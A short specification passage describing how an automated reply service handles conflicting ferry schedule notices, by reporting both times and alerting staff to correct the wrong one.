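**Conflicting notices.** If two notices disagree, the reply should give both times, with the date and language of each notice. The office can set a rule that the later notice applies, but the service should still mention the earlier one until somebody removes it. The service should also alert staff to each conflict so they can phone the ferry company and correct the wrong notice.
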